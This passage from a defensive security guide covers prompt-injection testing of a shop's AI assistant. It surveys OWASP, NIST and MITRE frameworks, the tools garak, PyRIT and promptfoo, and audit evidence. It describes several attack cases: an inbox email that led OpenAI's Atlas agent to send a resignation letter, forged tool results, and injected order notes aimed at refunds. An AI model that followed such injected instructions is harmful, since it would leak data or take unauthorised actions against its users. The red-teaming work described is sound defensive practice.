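The OWASP AI Exchange, which supplied much of the practical advice the shop has followed, describes an injection test in nine steps. The shop has already carried out most of them, from tailoring known attacks to the system to judging the harm of each success. One step is to vary the wording, encoding and format of known attacks. This falls short of an adaptive attack, because a program can swap synonyms or encodings without learning from the assistant's replies. OWASP gives limited weight to resisting such variations because the tools for producing them are easy to get, so resistance mainly rules out people who make no effort. For serious harms, it expects a system to withstand attackers who make an effort. A shop that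 stopped after the nine steps, without an adaptive search, would have little evidence that its assistant meets that expectation.

OWASP's third document, version 1.0 of the AI Security Verification Standard (AISVS), lists 191 requirements, each assigned to one of three levels. It has separate chapters on input validation and adversarial robustness. OWASP says most production systems should aim for at least level 2, which suits customer-facing AI and systems that process personal data, and the shop's assistant fits both descriptions.

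The AI Risk Management Framework from NIST, the US standards agency, covers governance, and OWASP presents AISVS as the source of testable controls to go with it. At the start of 2026, NIST was still gathering material on agents. A Federal Register notice (2026) asked for case studies, best practices and recommendations on securing them, which CAISI, the NIST centre behind the hijacking experiments, may use in technical guidelines and evaluation methods. According to the Technology Policy Institute's *Securing AI Agents NIST RFI Filings March 2026* (2026), the most common request in the replies was for NIST to extend its existing frameworks to agents instead of building a new one. Amazon and Microsoft were among those who asked for this. If NIST agrees, the shop could add its injection tests to the security controls it already documents.

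MITRE, a US non-profit research organisation, maintains ATLAS, a catalogue of the techniques attackers use against AI systems and of possible mitigations. ATLAS is mainly useful to the shop as a shared vocabulary, because a supplier, an auditor and an incident team will all understand a finding's ATLAS label in the same way. The shop can also use the catalogue to help decide what to test. Wilson (2025) argues in *Automating Generative AI Guidelines* that automated tests during development can evaluate how well one ATLAS mitigation, guidelines for a generative model, works against injection.

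| Document | Form | Where it helps the shop most |
|---|---|---|
| OWASP AI Testing Guide | 32 kinds of test | Checking that the plan has left nothing out |
| OWASP AI Exchange | Test procedures | Designing and judging the injection tests |
| OWASP AISVS | 191 requirements at three levels | Audits and contracts |
| NIST's AI Risk Management Framework | Governance | Assigning responsibility for the risk |
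| MITRE ATLAS | Techniques and mitigations | Labelling findings |

The documents overlap enough that one set of tests can serve several of them. OWASP's 2026 list of risks includes mappings to NIST and ATLAS, and HITRUST, which certifies companies' security, links one of its AI requirements to documents from OWASP, NIST and MITRE. None of these documents sets the shop's release limit. Under the AI Exchange, a system fails when the harm is unacceptable given how likely the attack is, and the company decides what it can accept.

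If the shop can't do everything at once, incident data suggest starting with the tools. For its new list, OWASP (2026) compared its contributors' ranking of risks with thousands of real incidents. In the announcement, Michael Bargury of the security firm Zenity says that expert judgement and the incident record agreed most clearly on excessive agency, where an AI system can do more than it should. Zenity supports the project and works in this field, but the conclusion fits the shop's own results, in which the three tool checks achieved more than any change to the filter.

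### What garak, PyRIT and promptfoo automate

Three open tools can save the shop from writing its own test program. Each sends attacks to a model or an application and evaluates the responses. *What do you mean by AI testing...?*, a post on Mozilla.ai's blog, explains that scanning tools create attacks for known risks, that users can add their own, and that results improve when users supply samples from the real application.

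| Tool | What it automates | What it leaves to the shop |
|---|---|---|
| garak | Scanning a model with a large stock of known attacks and scoring the replies | The shop's channels, accounts and rules |
| PyRIT | Building attacks in Python, including conversations that respond to the target | Programming the scenarios, and connecting them to the test copy |
| promptfoo | Running a file of test cases and checking each result against a stated condition | Writing conditions that look at refunds and emails as well as replies |

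The shop can use garak to compare models quickly before choosing one, PyRIT to run the adaptive search if it has a tester who can program, and promptfoo to run the regression suite. The course module *Automated AI Red Teaming at Scale* shows how to build all three into the pipeline that tests and releases code, so that the pipeline can stop a release if a gap has reopened.

OWASP's AI Exchange has reviewed these tools, but the review describes them as they were in September 2024, with some figures from that December. It listed NVIDIA as the developer of garak, Microsoft as the developer of PyRIT, and an open-source community as the developer of promptfoo. Most of promptfoo's code was under a free licence, but its attack-testing folder was proprietary. Before depending on a tool, the shop should check the project's own page for its current owner, licence and recent updates. Ownership matters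 because the owner may also sell the model or detector under test.

The review is also a weak guide to what each tool covers. It lists garak and PyRIT as covering only direct injection, promptfoo as covering only indirect injection, and PyRIT as handling speech recognition but not audio. A tester can check coverage faster by using each tool to try to get one harmless marker from an uploaded PDF to the model.

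Scanners have no built-in rule that an £80 refund needs approval. Someone has to write the success check that reads the payment log, create the second customer, and send the injected note through the checkout page. Someone also has to work out whether 200 successful attacks have one cause or five.

### Joining ordinary application security

Finding 14 involved a forged tool result and a language model, but the missing ownership check is an ordinary web-security fault that someone who never thought about AI could have found. The shop should therefore include the assistant in its existing security work. AISVS also depends on that work, because OWASP leaves general application security out of it and tells organisations to apply its older web application standard alongside.

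**Threat modelling** means working out who might attack a system, and how, before building it. The shop's table of channels and tools belongs in the threat model. When someone proposes letting the assistant read product reviews too, the team can add a row for them and see that any reviewer could then try to cause a refund.

**Access-control tests** check what each user can reach. Besides the lookup tool, the shop needs to test the search index behind its help pages, especially if staff-only notes share it. OWASP advises querying the index directly with different users' credentials. If it returns a passage that the user isn't allowed to see, the test has failed even if the model doesn't use it, because the text has already left the protected area. OWASP also recommends deleting or restricting a document, then checking that it disappears from the index and any cache. Otherwise the assistant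 could keep reading a supplier's poisoned page after the shop has removed it from its site.

**Code review** can find gaps before anyone writes an injection. The reviewer looks for every place where the application adds text to the model's input without calling the filter, and for every tool that accepts an account number, address or amount from the model without checking it.

**Penetration testing** means attacking the whole application with permission. A malicious file might exploit a flaw in the program that extracts text from attachments, crashing it or running code. OWASP warns that a server connecting a model to its tools may be open to SQL injection and other web attacks. It recommends combining penetration tests with prompt-injection tests, since an attacker can use both kinds of attack. For example, a prompt injection might make the assistant pass a database command to a tool that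 no customer can reach directly.

**Incident response** needs preparation because the usual first step is to switch off the affected system, which would leave customers without support. The shop should be able to switch off the refund or email tool on its own and pass those requests to staff. After an attack, the team saves the logs, searches other conversations for the same text or the same rejected calls, and works out whose data was leaked. If an address has leaked, UK data-protection law may require the shop to tell the regulator within 72 hours. A yearly rehearsal in the test copy would show whether the staff on duty know how to switch off one tool and whether the logs contain enough to identify the affected customers.

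These tests require several kinds of knowledge. In its announcement of a guide to attack-testing generative AI, OWASP (2025) notes that mature organisations involve security, AI and legal staff. Many failures in document search come from broken permissions or unfiltered files, which a prompt specialist could easily overlook.

### OpenAI's response loop for Atlas

ChatGPT Atlas is OpenAI's browser, with an agent mode in which a model reads web pages, clicks and types on the user's behalf. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a security update the company made after discovering a new class of injections.

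OpenAI found them with an attacking model that, like the later GPT-Red, was trained with reinforcement learning and tried out injections before submitting one. It tried them on a simulator that returned a full record of the browser agent's reasoning and actions. OpenAI doesn't show users that reasoning, so its attacker had better information than an outsider would have.

In one attack, the injection was in an email in the user's inbox. When the user later asked the agent to write an out-of-office reply, the agent read the email and sent the user's chief executive a letter of resignation instead. According to OpenAI, its attacker could lead the agent through harmful tasks of tens or even hundreds of steps, and used strategies that had not appeared in the company's human testing or in outside reports.

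OpenAI then used its discoveries in three ways, and the shop can adapt each of them:

| Source | OpenAI's response | The shop's version |
|---|---|---|
| Injections that still succeed | Trains the agent against them, starting with those it currently fails, and releases the new model | Sends a varied sample to the suppliers of its model and detector |
| Traces that reveal weaknesses outside the model | Changes the monitoring, the safety instructions in the model's input or other safeguards | Adds tool checks and connects missing channels to the filter |
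| Attacks seen on the live system | Imitates them in the loop and changes its defences | Reproduces them in the test copy and adds them to the regression suite |

The December update gave all Atlas users a retrained model and strengthened the safeguards around it. An organisation that only sent its discoveries to its detector's supplier would miss the chance to strengthen the safeguards it controls.

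OpenAI's account is a good model for organising the work but weak evidence that Atlas became safer. OpenAI gives no attack success rate before or after the update, no figure for performance on ordinary tasks and no time from discovery to repair. It also doesn't report whether the retrained agent resisted techniques absent from its training. The company says that prompt injection is unlikely ever to be fully solved, and it still advises users to stay logged out where possible, read confirmation requests carefully and give the agent narrow instructions. The shop can track its own repair times by recording four dates for every finding: discovery, stopgap, repair and successful retest. If the time from discovery to repair grows from one week to six, the shop needs more developers on repairs before it pays for more testing.

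### What an auditor or customer can ask for

A company buying the shop's assistant for its own website might ask for a security certificate. Jannawar points out that SOC 2 and ISO 27001, two common standards for corporate security, don't cover prompt injection. A certificate can still be useful evidence about access rights and staff procedures, but the buyer has to ask separately for the injection tests.

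| Evidence | What to check |
|---|---|
| Scope | It lists every channel and tool, and everything that nobody tested |
| Versions and dates | They match the system now in use |
| Attacker models | They state what the attacker knew and how many attempts each scenario allowed |
| Results | They give successes and totals by channel and technique, with benign utility and false positives |
| Success checks | A person has rescored a sample of the runs |
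| Finding records | Each has an owner, a repair and a retest, or a named person who accepted the risk |
| Release decisions | The limit predates the test, and someone signed every exception |
| Live logs | They show that the filter ran on every channel |

The Cloud Security Alliance also recommends checking that assessors are qualified and independent, and setting up procedures to preserve evidence. An auditor can learn a lot by choosing one finding at random and following it from the original trace to the retest. A customer needs only the results, but an auditor may also need to see the injected text, which they can read in the shop's restricted store without taking a copy.

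Precise requirements make this easier. The financial-software foundation FINOS has drafted a requirement that untrusted input, including user queries, retrieved data and tool output, be validated before it reaches the model. The shop's unfiltered checkout notes would have violated it. Under a companion requirement, the application must block or clean any input in which it detects an injection. An application could meet that requirement even if its detector missed nearly every injection, so the auditor also needs the catch rate. Contracts can refer to AISVS requirements by number, but OWASP advises including the version because the numbers may change.

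Suppliers often offer a much shorter statement, such as "tested against thousands of attacks". The shop could truthfully have said this before it repaired anything, when it had run up to 8,000 adaptive attempts and the informed attacker had broken eight of the 20 paths. The statement would also be true if every attack were a rewording of one technique typed into the chat box. It leaves out how many attacks succeeded, what counted as a success, whether the attacker could adapt, which version the supplier tested and whether the assistant still did its job.

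The shop could give its customers a short but more useful statement: "In November we gave an attacker who knew our defences up to 200 attempts on each of four routes through order notes. The attacker obtained no refund, no outside email and no other customer's data, but extracted a test value from our system prompt. The assistant completed 88 of 100 ordinary tasks before our final adjustments."
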